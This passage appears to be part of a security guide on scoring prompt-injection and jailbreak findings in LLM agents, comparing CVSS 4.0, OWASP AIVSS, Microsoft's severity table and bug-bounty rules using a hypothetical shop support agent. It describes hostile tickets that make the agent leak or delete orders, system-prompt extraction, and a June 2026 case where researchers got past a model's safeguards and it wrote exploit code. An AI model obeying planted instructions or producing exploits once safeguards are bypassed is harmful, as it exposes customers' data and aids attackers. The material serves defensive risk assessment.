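Vendors and public databases usually publish only the Base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. FIRST asks anyone who quotes a score to label it by the metrics used: CVSS-B for Base alone, CVSS-BT for Base and Threat, CVSS-BE for Base and Environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

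The Threat group has one metric, exploit maturity, which can be Attacked, Proof-of-Concept (exploit code is public, but nobody has reported an attack) or Unreported. If the assessor leaves it undefined, the calculator scores it as Attacked, so threat information can only lower a score. Finding A would fall to 7.4 with Proof-of-Concept and 6.3 with Unreported.

The team has no reliable information about attempts on the shop's agent, so it leaves the metric undefined and Finding A stays at 8.7. The shop knows of no published attack on the agent, which seems to support Unreported. Attacked might apply instead, because it also covers tools that make attempts easier, and tools for generating prompt injections are widely available. FIRST defined the metric for particular flaws in particular products and does not say whether a general-purpose tool counts.

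Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. Most replace a Base value with one that reflects local conditions, and the other three describe how much the organisation needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from FIRST's CVSS SIG recommends using them with the Threat metric. It argues that Base scores overstate the danger for most organisations, since only three to five percent of published vulnerabilities have known exploits.

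In the guide's running example, a flaw with a Base score of 9.3 scores 8.7 when the system is behind a firewall, and 7.7 when an intrusion prevention system also protects it. The score stays at 7.7 if the system is also available only at certain times, even though this makes an attack harder.

The CVSS SIG advises organisations to validate a control before lowering a score because of it. This matters for injection filters, since adaptive attackers usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. A filter that has done well only against a fixed list of attacks is a weak reason to raise the attack complexity.

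Environmental scores can also understate a control's effect. If an employee had to approve every order change and disclosure, Finding A's User Interaction metric would change to Active and its score would fall only from 8.7 to 8.5, even if the employee caught nearly every attack. If the order tools could only read orders, the score would fall to 7.1. CVSS scores reflect limits on what an agent can do much more clearly than they reflect approval requirements.

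### Scores in published records

Records classified under CWE-1427, the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompt injection, show how assessors handle these choices. The twelve records below, published between June and November 2026, have version 4.0 scores. The table splits each vector into harm and difficulty, and leaves out the subsequent-system metrics where all three are None.

| Product and record | What an attacker can do | Version 4.0 score | Harm | Difficulty of the attack | Version 3.1 score |
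|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents Tools, Python tool (CVE-2026-78379) | Run code on the agent's host | 9.2 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N | 8.1 |
| Vibe-Trading (CVE-2026-114107) | Run commands with full system rights | 8.7 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | 8.8 |
| LangAlpha (CVE-2026-109440) | Run code and steal secrets | 8.7 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | 8.8 |
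| MoviePilot (CVE-2026-77931) | Run commands on the host | 8.7 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | 8.8 |
| Johnson Controls EasyIO installer (CVE-2026-106020) | Hijack the order in which software searches for files | 8.6 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H | AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H/UI:P | none |
| Eclipse Theia, file names (CVE-2026-44688) | Steal data or run commands | 8.4 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A | none |
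| Eclipse Theia, prompt templates (CVE-2026-46580) | Steal data or run commands | 8.4 | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A | none |
| Context7 (CVE-2026-75130) | Steal credentials and delete files through connected coding agents | 6.4 | VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P | 9.0 |
| Strands Agents Tools, environment tool (CVE-2026-115415) | Read credentials and keys | 5.9 | VC:H/VI:N/VA:N | AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:A | 6.5 |
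| DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653) | Insert instructions into the model's prompt | 5.3 | VC:L/VI:L/VA:L | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | 6.3 |
| OpsTree REMS (CVE-2026-126767) | Read the system prompt | 5.3 | VC:L/VI:N/VA:N | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N | 4.3 |
| Vikunja veans (CVE-2026-123498) | Change a developer's code or run commands | 2.1 | VC:L/VI:L/VA:N | AV:N/AC:H/AT:P/PR:L/UI:P | 3.7 |

Six more records have only version 3.1 scores, which range from 4.3 to 9.8. Prompt injection has no typical severity, so a policy that gave every injection the same rating would be wrong most of the time. Much of the spread comes from the tools the model can use. Most of the agents that can run commands score above 8, while REMS, which leaked only its prompt, has the same vector and score that the shop gave Finding B.

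The assessors' judgement also accounts for some of the spread in scores. MoviePilot and Vikunja veans can both end up running an attacker's commands, but MoviePilot scores 8.7 and Vikunja veans scores 2.1. For Vikunja veans, the security company VulnCheck chose high attack complexity, an attack requirement and only low impacts. Its description does not explain why those commands would do little damage.

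The Context7 record on the Common Weakness Enumeration listing shows how much the score depends on where the assessor draws the system boundary. Context7 supplies software documentation to coding agents, and the agents do the damage on their users' machines. VulnCheck assigned all the harm to subsequent systems, which gives a score of 6.4 in CVSS version 4.0. If an assessor counted the connected agent as part of the vulnerable system, the same harm would score 8.6. Version 3.1 instead raises the score when harm crosses into another system, so the flaw scores 9.0 (Critical) in that version.

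Assessors also differ on whether needing an account counts as requiring privileges. In nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images, an agent automatically read every issue that users filed on GitHub, much as the shop's agent reads tickets. The attacker needed a GitHub account, but the vector has PR:N (no privileges required). In REMS, the attacker also had to sign in, and VulnCheck chose PR:L (low privileges required).

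These records are a rough guide at best. VulnCheck scored six of the twelve in the table, so the three identical scores of 8.7 reflect one assessor's habit rather than independent agreement. Some records may also be misclassified. In the Johnson Controls description, a language model appears only in the name of the weakness, and the record scored 9.8 is for a calculator service that passed users' expressions to a function that runs code. Under the entry's guidance, assessors should consider other classes for indirect injection and jailbreaks, yet several of the records describe indirect injection.

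### Scoring a chain of steps

CVSS rates individual flaws, but attackers often combine them. FIRST lets assessors score such a chain by taking the least restrictive exploitability metrics and the most serious impacts among its flaws, if they also list each flaw with its own score. In its example, one flaw gives a remote attacker a limited foothold and scores 5.3. Another requires a local account, gives full control and scores 8.5. The chain lets a remote attacker take full control and scores 8.7.

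For the shop, the chain runs from Finding B to Finding A and scores 8.7 under FIRST's method, the same as Finding A alone. Reading the prompt makes the attack more likely to succeed, but CVSS has no metric for that.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score longer chains in a hospital assistant. They were responding in part to a study of 56 attacks on language models, which found that version 3.1 barely separates one attack from another when each is scored alone. They draw an attack-defence tree, with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below, and defences attached to the steps they hinder. Each step gets the exploitability part of a version 3.1 score:

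E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each metric value has a fixed weight. For an attack like Finding A, E is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.8. Where the attacker can choose between steps, the tree uses the highest E, because the attacker will pick the easiest step. It uses the lowest E where the attacker needs every step, because the hardest one sets the difficulty. The tree counts impact only at the goal, to avoid counting the same harm at every step.

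In the worked example, an attacker who wants patient records can gain control of the model's input by an easy route (2.8) or a harder one (1.6), and must then carry out an injection (2.1). The path's exploitability is 2.1, the lower of the scores for the easy route and the injection. A complete loss of confidentiality adds 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6, for a score of 5.7. Defences change the metrics of particular steps. For example, multi-factor login raises the privileges required, and human review adds user interaction. Logging leaves E unchanged because it does not make an individual attack harder. A team can therefore use the tree to find where one control would weaken several paths at once.

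One weakness of the arithmetic is that it takes the lowest value, so a path with five steps rated 2.1 scores the same as a path with one, although the attack could fail at each extra step.

The other problem is that adding a harder way in can lower a path's score. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the injection as highly complex if at least half of the ways in are highly complex. Suppose an attacker has one easy way in, and the injection's E is 2.8. Adding a harder way in produces a tie, which lowers E to 1.6. With Finding A's impacts, the path's score would fall from 8.8 to 7.5, even though the attacker can still use the easy way. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule for ties conservative, but it makes the system look safer than it is. The trees are useful for deciding where to put controls, but the path scores need checking by hand.

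### Harms that CVSS leaves out

If a customer gets the shop's agent to write racist abuse or instructions for making a weapon, the agent doesn't leak, change or delete anyone's order. All six impact metrics are None, so the score is 0.0 however harmful the text is. The same applies to biased answers and most bad advice.

Misleading content is less clear-cut, because FIRST defines integrity by how trustworthy information is. Nagaraja and Bahsi use this definition to score manipulated medical guidance as a high loss of integrity. That seems reasonable when an attacker changes what a doctor reads. It is harder to justify when users prompt a chatbot to produce false statements that only they see, since no one has altered data that others rely on.

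FIRST lets an organisation raise the Environmental score if exploiting a flaw could predictably cause at least one major injury. But it places financial losses, damage to reputation, regulatory requirements and the number of customers affected outside CVSS, and expects organisations to weigh them separately.

The usual reply to complaints about these gaps is that FIRST designed CVSS to describe the technical characteristics of flaws in software, hardware and firmware, not to judge what a system writes. On this view, a jailbreak's score of 0.0 is correct within that scope but doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. This is a fair defence of the standard, but a company that sorts all its AI findings by CVSS score will still put its worst content failures at the bottom of the list.

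FIRST allows others to extend CVSS for matters it does not cover. An extension must put its new metrics in a separate group and leave the existing definitions and formulas unchanged. It may adjust the final score, as long as the result stays between 0 and 10.

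## Adjusting the score for what an agent can do

One such extension is AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which OWASP publishes. It takes a finding's CVSS score, raises it according to what the agent can do, and lowers the result if the owner has working controls. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later version had appeared by early December 2026.

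### The ten factors

The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the values, so the factor sum is between 0 and 10. The table summarizes OWASP's rubric and lists the shop's values for Finding A.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Finding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
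| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority, such as cloud or database access | 1 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives planning and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0 |
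| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full trace of every decision | Partial logs and hidden reasoning | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions | 0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Takes on new roles while running | 0 |
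| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among many agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompt or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

Several of these values are easy to choose because no employee approves the agent's actions, the agent starts afresh with each ticket, and ordinary sentences in a ticket lead directly to tool calls. The tools are harder to score. They reach only one database, but their account has rights over every customer's orders, so the team chose 1 rather than 0.5. Non-determinism is 1 because the only guardrail is the system prompt. Opacity is 0.5 because the shop logs every tool call but cannot see why the model made it. The factor sum is 4.5.

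The agent scores 0 for identity because it always uses the same account, even though that account's unrestricted access makes Finding A possible. If the shop redesigned the agent to work with the limited rights of whichever customer filed the ticket, the agent would be safer but would score 0.5 or 1, because it would take on different roles while running. A high value for a factor is therefore not always a reason to remove the feature behind it.

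### The equation and its two multipliers

The equation is

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

Here F is the factor sum, T is the threat multiplier and M is the mitigation factor. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The factors and the threat multiplier determine how much of that gap is added to the CVSS score, and OWASP calls the added amount the agentic uplift.

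The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets this value close to 1.00 because an attack on an agent is often ordinary text that needs no compiling, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 if the owner has no effective controls, which is the default. It is 0.83 if the controls are incomplete, hard to enforce reliably, or untested against realistic attackers. It is 0.67 if the owner has tested the controls, they work consistently in live use and, where applicable, the action is blocked when a control fails.

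The CVSS score must come from version 4.0, because version 3.1 uses different metrics. It should also be the Base score, because a score that includes Threat or Environmental metrics would make a team count exploit maturity or its own controls twice, once in CVSS and again in AIVSS.

### Finding A

Finding A has a CVSS score of 8.7, which is 1.3 points below the maximum of 10. With a factor sum of 4.5 and the default threat multiplier, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 0.57. With no mitigation, the score rises to 9.3 and the finding moves from High to Critical. With partial mitigation the score would be 7.7 (High), and with strong mitigation 6.2 (Medium).

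The shop has no controls outside the model, so 9.3 is the right score for now. If it added an injection filter tested only against a fixed list of attacks, it could claim partial mitigation at most. To claim strong mitigation, it would need results from tests against attackers who adapt.

The mitigation factor affects Finding A's score far more than the ten factors do. Relabelling the mitigation from weak to strong lowers the score by 3.1 points. Raising the factor sum from 0 to 10 only moves the unmitigated score from 8.7 to 10.0, and any sum of 2.0 or more makes the finding Critical. The threat multiplier also has little effect, since the score is still 9.0 with the value for an unknown exploit. A reviewer with limited time should therefore examine the evidence for the controls.

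### Two scores for Finding B

Finding B has a CVSS score of 5.3. If the team uses the whole agent's factor sum of 4.5, the adjusted score is 7.4 (High). But most of those factors have little to do with a leaked prompt. The attack doesn't use the order tools or need the agent to change anything, and the leak is visible in the reply. If the team counts only language and non-determinism, the factor sum is 2.0 and the adjusted score is 6.2 (Medium).

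| | No or weak mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A (factor sum 4.5) | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Finding B, all the agent's factors (4.5) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Finding B, relevant factors only (2.0) | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

OWASP's wording supports both approaches. The rubric defines a value of 0 as "the agent does not possess this characteristic", and in the introduction to the factors, OWASP tells the assessor to examine the system. By that reading, every finding in the shop's agent gets the same factor sum. But OWASP also calls the uplift specific to the vulnerability and tells assessors to go through the factors for each vulnerability. In its worked examples, some factors get 0 because they are irrelevant to the attack. In one, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library that an agent uses. The language factor gets 0 because the attack works through code, although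 the agent presumably still takes instructions in natural language.

Counting only relevant factors seems better, since it matches the examples and reflects differences between findings. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in scoring 48 threats to a protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. It counts a factor only if that factor applies to the path of the attack. It also counts non-determinism only if a decision by the model helps the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, tools, model settings or policy while running.

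This approach leaves more room for argument. Someone could argue that autonomy is relevant to Finding B because no employee checks the reply before the agent sends it. That would raise the factor sum to 3.0 and the score to 6.7. Finding B stays Medium up to a sum of 3.5 and becomes High at 4.0. The team should choose one approach before it scores anything, apply it to every finding and write it next to the score. OWASP makes reporting the inputs optional, but without them a reader cannot tell whether a 7.4 would have been a 6.2 under a different approach.

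### What the formula does to a list of findings

Without mitigation, the formula moves every score a fixed fraction of the way from its CVSS value to 10. For the shop's agent, with the factor sum of 4.5 and the default threat multiplier, that fraction is about 44%. Findings that share these values therefore keep their CVSS order, but the gaps between them shrink. For example, findings A and B are 3.4 points apart in CVSS and 1.9 apart in AIVSS.

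OWASP tells practitioners to set priorities by the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS ranking, because amplification can significantly change the order. Within a single agent, the order can change only if findings differ in their factors, threat multiplier or mitigation factor. It hardly changes in OWASP's own ten examples, which the table lists by CVSS score, with the scores from version 0.5 for comparison. All ten version 0.8 scores assume the default threat multiplier and no mitigation.

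| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS v0.8 | AIVSS v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over an agent that directs other agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Injection makes an agent misuse code tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Malicious code in an agent's software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Deepfaked identity used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
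| One message causes errors in a series of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Insider poisons an agent's document store | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Missing logs hide what agents did | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Gradual injection shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

Only one pair changes order, with the series of errors (9.4) moving above the deepfake (9.3). Both are Critical, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent.

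The bands change much more than the order. AIVSS rates seven of the ten examples Critical and three High, while CVSS alone rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. A team with these ten findings would have seven top priorities under AIVSS and, if it followed OWASP's advice about bands, no way to choose among them. The examples may be unrepresentative, since OWASP chose them to illustrate serious risks in capable agents. But Finding A is still Critical, even though the shop's agent has a lower factor sum than any of the examples.

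Some of the examples also apply the rubric loosely. OWASP uses the goal-shifting example to show how much an agent's design can matter, and gives self-modification the full value of 1 because the agent updates its own goal during the conversation. The rubric reserves that value for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A value of 0.5 would lower the example's score to 6.7, and a value of 0, which the restriction used by Aviv and colleagues implies, would lower it to 6.3. Both scores are Medium instead of High.

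### Zero, ceiling and floor

The uplift grows with the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, so it is largest for flaws with the lowest CVSS scores. A finding with a CVSS score of 0 and a factor sum of 6.5 gets an AIVSS score of 6.3, near the top of the Medium band, even though its CVSS score means it does no harm.

In the shop's agent, with all factors counted, a finding with a CVSS score of 0 scores 4.4 under AIVSS. This score describes the agent, not the text it produces, so racist abuse and a harmless reply in rhyme would both get a 4.4. AIVSS therefore doesn't fill the gap that CVSS leaves for harmful content. A team that uses AIVSS should make its own rule that a CVSS score of 0 stays 0, and should rate harmful content by some other method.

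Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no finding with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is Medium. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3. The CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor", is a minimum only before the assessor applies the mitigation factor. With strong mitigation, both of the shop's findings score below their CVSS values.

Good controls should lower a score, but all strong controls get the same reduction. Suppose one control cuts the success rate of Finding A from 6% to 0.5% and another cuts it to 0.005%. If the assessor calls both strong, the finding scores 6.2 in either case, although an attacker would need about a hundred times as many attempts against the better control. OWASP attributes the limit of 0.67 to the residual risk from agents' unpredictable behaviour. But the factor also scales the CVSS part of the score,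 which would be there even if the flaw were in ordinary software.

### Counting the same feature twice

CVSS already reflects some of what an agent can do, as the scores for published flaws showed, so the ten factors partly count the same things again. Finding A has high impacts in CVSS because the order tools can open, change and delete every order, and the tools factor raises the score again for the same reason. Because no employee gives approval, user interaction is None in the CVSS vector and autonomy scores 1. OWASP also asks assessors to set the CVSS impact on subsequent systems according to everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents, and both of these are among the ten factors.

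A single control can lower the AIVSS score three times. If an employee had to approve every order change and disclosure, Finding A's CVSS score would fall to 8.5 and autonomy to 0, which would give an AIVSS score of 9.0, still Critical. If the assessor also counted the approval as strong mitigation, the AIVSS score would be 6.0, or Medium. The equation allows this, so two careful assessors could give the same finding different severity ratings.

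Randomness can lower one part of the score and raise the other. If an assessor treats the attack's unreliability as an attack requirement, Finding A's CVSS score falls from 8.7 to 7.7. AIVSS then adds points for non-determinism, because the owner cannot rely on the agent's behaviour. With the lower CVSS score and the same factors, Finding A's AIVSS score is 8.7, which is High. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the result is hard to interpret.

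AIVSS is most useful where CVSS has no suitable metric. If hostile instructions stay in an agent's long-term memory, they can do harm after the attacker has left. If nobody can trace an agent's decisions, the owner may take longer to notice an attack. Both are good reasons to rate a finding higher, but they hardly apply to the shop, whose agent has no long-term memory and keeps a log of its tool calls.

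### The argument for an uplift

OWASP's central argument is that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in passive software. In its example, an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0 gives an attacker access to the database behind a reporting tool, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw might read the data, work out what it means and email it to a competitor. An agent can also combine several flaws to reach a goal, and it can turn words in a document into actions in another system.

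That is a sound argument for taking the agent into account, since a team that scored only the original flaw would miss the email, but it is a weaker argument for this formula. OWASP calls agentic capabilities a "force multiplier", which suggests that they should add most to the worst flaws, yet the formula adds least to them. With the same factor sum of 4.5, Finding B gains 2.1 points and Finding A only 0.6. This is partly unavoidable, because any scale that stops at 10 has to compress scores near the top. But as a result, even the SQL injection would need a factor sum of at least 5.0 to become Critical, which is more than the shop's agent has.

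The uplift is also meant to help the owner choose a repair. When it is much larger than the CVSS score, as in the goal-shifting example, OWASP advises constraining the agent instead of focusing on patching the flaw. The owner can reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch fully prevents.

The size of the uplift is a poor guide to when the advice applies, though. For the shop's agent, the uplift exceeds the CVSS score only if the CVSS score is about 3.0 or lower. Finding A has a small uplift, but cutting the agent's permissions is still the right fix. If the order tools could only read orders, the finding's CVSS score would fall to 7.1, the tools factor to 0 and the AIVSS score to 8.1. Most of the drop in the AIVSS score would come from the lower CVSS score. The shop can learn more by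 recalculating the whole score for each proposed change than by looking at the uplift.

OWASP also warns that patching a flaw without constraining the agent will not reduce the AIVSS risk by much. This follows from how the formula treats a CVSS score of 0. If the owner of the goal-shifting assistant fixed the flaw completely, bringing its CVSS score to 0, the formula would still give 6.3. In practice the owner would close the finding, so the 6.3 is not evidence that the patch would have failed.

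### How version 0.5 differed

TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. That version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. An unknown exploit had a multiplier of 0.91 instead of 0.50. The equation had no mitigation factor, and the list of factors included goal-driven planning instead of version 0.8's language factor. With a factor sum of 4.5, Finding A would have scored 6.4 (Medium).

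Averaging meant that a severe flaw could score far below its CVSS score if the agent had few capabilities. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the library attack a factor sum of only 1.0, because the agent was only affected by an ordinary software flaw, and said the resulting score of 5.0 correctly moderated the high CVSS score. In version 0.8, OWASP changed both the equation and its judgement of this case, giving it a factor sum of 6.5 and a score of 9.7. The new equation alone would have raised the score to 9.4, and the new factor values alone to 7.7.

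People still use the older version. Aviv and colleagues used it to score their 48 threats in August 2026, five months after version 0.8 came out, and eight reached the High band. One of the eight, an attack that puts hostile text into an agent's context before the user authorises a payment, scored 7.2. Version 0.8 would give it 9.4 with the same CVSS score of 8.3 and factor sum of 6.5.

In an attack that reuses a payment authorisation, a single agent can repeat the payment only in sequence, while several agents can do it at the same time. Counting this multi-agent factor raised the AIVSS score from 6.3 to 6.7. In version 0.8 the same change would raise it from 9.3 to 9.4, so an AIVSS score is close to meaningless without its version number.

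### Evidence that could set the constants

OWASP says the framework's designers agreed on the 0.67 limit as a provisional value, and it plans to adjust the limit as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It also invites suggestions about the factor weights. For now the numbers are expert opinion, so a team should not treat a difference of a few tenths as a measurement.

Researchers could evaluate the mitigation factor by testing the same agent with and without a control, against attackers who adapt. The tests would need to record damage as well as success rates, since a control might stop most disclosures but no deletions. For the threat multiplier, researchers could follow agent flaws with and without published exploits, and count how many of each attackers used within, say, 90 days. If the two groups differed little, 0.50 would be too low for an unknown exploit.

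The ten factors need a different kind of test. The shop could make copies of its agent that differ in one capability, such as approval or write access, run the same 20 tickets against each copy and compare the worst results. It could then change two capabilities together to see whether their effects add up. AIVSS assumes that they do, and that each factor matters equally. For some combinations, the effects seem unlikely to simply add up. An agent that can both read secrets and send messages is much more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which rates add-on skills for agents, has a separate measure for this effect, which is higher for skills that make it possible to read data and then send it out, or to run code and then keep it running.

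*SkillVetBench* (2026) uses such a measure in a score with unequal weights. It rates five properties of a skill from 0 to 3, gives three a weight of 2 and the other two a weight of 1.5, and scales the result to 10. A skill for controlling Windows gets 8.0. The properties include data sensitivity, which is not one of the ten AIVSS factors. The contrast shows that equal weights are also a choice, though unequal weights are better only if evidence supports them.

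Records of real incidents could show which capabilities were present when agents did serious harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 451 records in OWASP's categories of agentic risk. In one, a research demonstration ran an attacker's code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. The registry uses the categories to index how things went wrong, and explicitly not to score severity. Autonomy might also appear in most incidents simply because most agents are autonomous, so researchers would need to know how many similar agents ran without an incident to estimate how much autonomy adds to the risk.

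Expert judgement could help set the severity bands, as it did for CVSS, if experts compared pairs of agent findings without seeing their scores. In December 2025, OWASP asked its own contributors to rank the ten risk categories. They put access control violations first, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. However, the worked example about goal manipulation has the lowest score of all the examples. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom of the survey, but the example for that category scores 9.4. Because the survey ranked whole categories and each example is a single scenario, the two lists don't strictly conflict, and the survey cannot confirm that the scores are right.

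## Rating by outcome, and rating jailbreaks

Some companies use a table instead of a formula. The assessor looks up what the attacker achieved and reads off the severity. Microsoft (2023) added a table of this kind for AI flaws to its existing severity classification, which still covers ordinary flaws in AI products. For example, if someone copies a model's weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft rates that like any other leak.

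### Microsoft's table

Microsoft uses four severity levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. These are the entries that matter most for LLM applications.

| Flaw | Outcome or data affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions on another user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but a user has to click at least once | Important |
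| Prompt injection | Changes only the model's output | Content issue |
| Poisoned model or training data | The model makes decisions or produces content for other users | Critical |
| Poisoned model or training data | Only the attacker is affected | Low |
| Copying a model by querying it | Confidential model | Critical |
| Extracting another user's input | Confidential input | Important |
| Extracting another user's input | General or public input | Low |
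| Extracting the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

Finding A is Critical because the agent discloses other customers' orders without anyone but the attacker having to act. The 6% success rate does not affect this rating. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table has no rule for how much weight to give that.

A table leaves assessors less to argue about than CVSS does. Finding A's CVSS score changes by a full point depending on whether unreliable success counts as an attack requirement, a question Microsoft's assessors never have to settle. The table also lowers the rating more when a human must approve actions. If an employee had to approve every order change and disclosure, Finding A would probably drop to Important, whereas its CVSS score would fall by only 0.2.

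The drawback is that very different findings get the same rating. An injection that exposes one customer's delivery address is Critical, and so is one that exposes the whole order database. In the rows for prompt injection, the rating doesn't depend on how sensitive the data is, although it does in the rows for extracted input. So if an injection makes a model repeat another user's confidential message, an assessor could defend either Critical or Important.

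The table also has a gap, because its two highest ratings for prompt injection both require harm to another user. If a hostile ticket made the shop's agent delete the shop's own product descriptions, no row would fit. Microsoft reserves the right to classify such cases at its discretion, but a company that borrows the table should add a row for damage to itself.

Microsoft assesses content issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. A company without such a process could start from the questions in the OWASP AI Exchange guide. For offensive or dangerous text, the questions cover the audience, what the owner has told users about the system, and how hard it would be to get the same information from the internet or a public model. For misleading text, they cover the context, including any legal disclaimers. If a customer tricks the shop's agent into quoting a price of one dollar,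 the severity depends largely on whether a court would hold the shop to that price.

### What other vendors pay for

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also rank outcomes. According to SecurityWeek, Google's bounty for AI products pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. In Google's standard products, the maximum is $15,000 for both. Because the amounts also depend on the product's importance to the company, they are only a rough guide to severity. Microsoft's table does not distinguish between reading another user's data and changing it.

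OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection in which a third party hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Finding A could qualify despite its 6% success rate, because that figure is an average over 20 tickets. A researcher would submit only the best ticket, which might work nearly every time.

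A threshold like this probably keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on reports they cannot reproduce. It would be a poor rule for the shop's own team, because an attacker can keep filing tickets until one works.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme, especially those with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, according to Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*. Anthropic accepts jailbreaks that concern hacking and has proposed a scale for rating them.

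### Four features for ranking agent findings

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends ranking findings in agents by four features: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The guide assigns no points or weights, so the features work best for ordering findings that already have the same severity rating.

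Finding A ranks high on the first feature because the agent can change any order without approval. It ranks low on persistence and spread because the agent starts afresh with each ticket and works alone. If the shop gave the agent a memory that carried over between tickets, one hostile ticket could affect how it treated later customers until someone noticed and cleared the memory. Microsoft's rating would still be Critical, but the shop would have a good reason to fix that flaw first.

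AIVSS has factors for autonomy, persistence and work with other agents, but none for irreversibility, which can change how the outcomes of Finding A compare. The shop can restore a deleted order from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. If the backups are good, the eight disclosures in the test may matter more than the single deletion, even though deletion looks worse and Google offers higher rewards for it in flagship products.

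For applications that search a document store, the guide adds two questions: whether the attack bypasses access controls, and whether it affects a single document or a source that many users share.

### Why jailbreaks need another scale

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write working malware. The chatbot's owner loses no data, and the malware's victims may never have used the chatbot. CVSS gives the jailbreak a score of 0.0, and Microsoft's table classifies it as a content issue. The harm depends mainly on how much the answer adds to what the user could already do, which neither method measures.

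A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order unprecedented.

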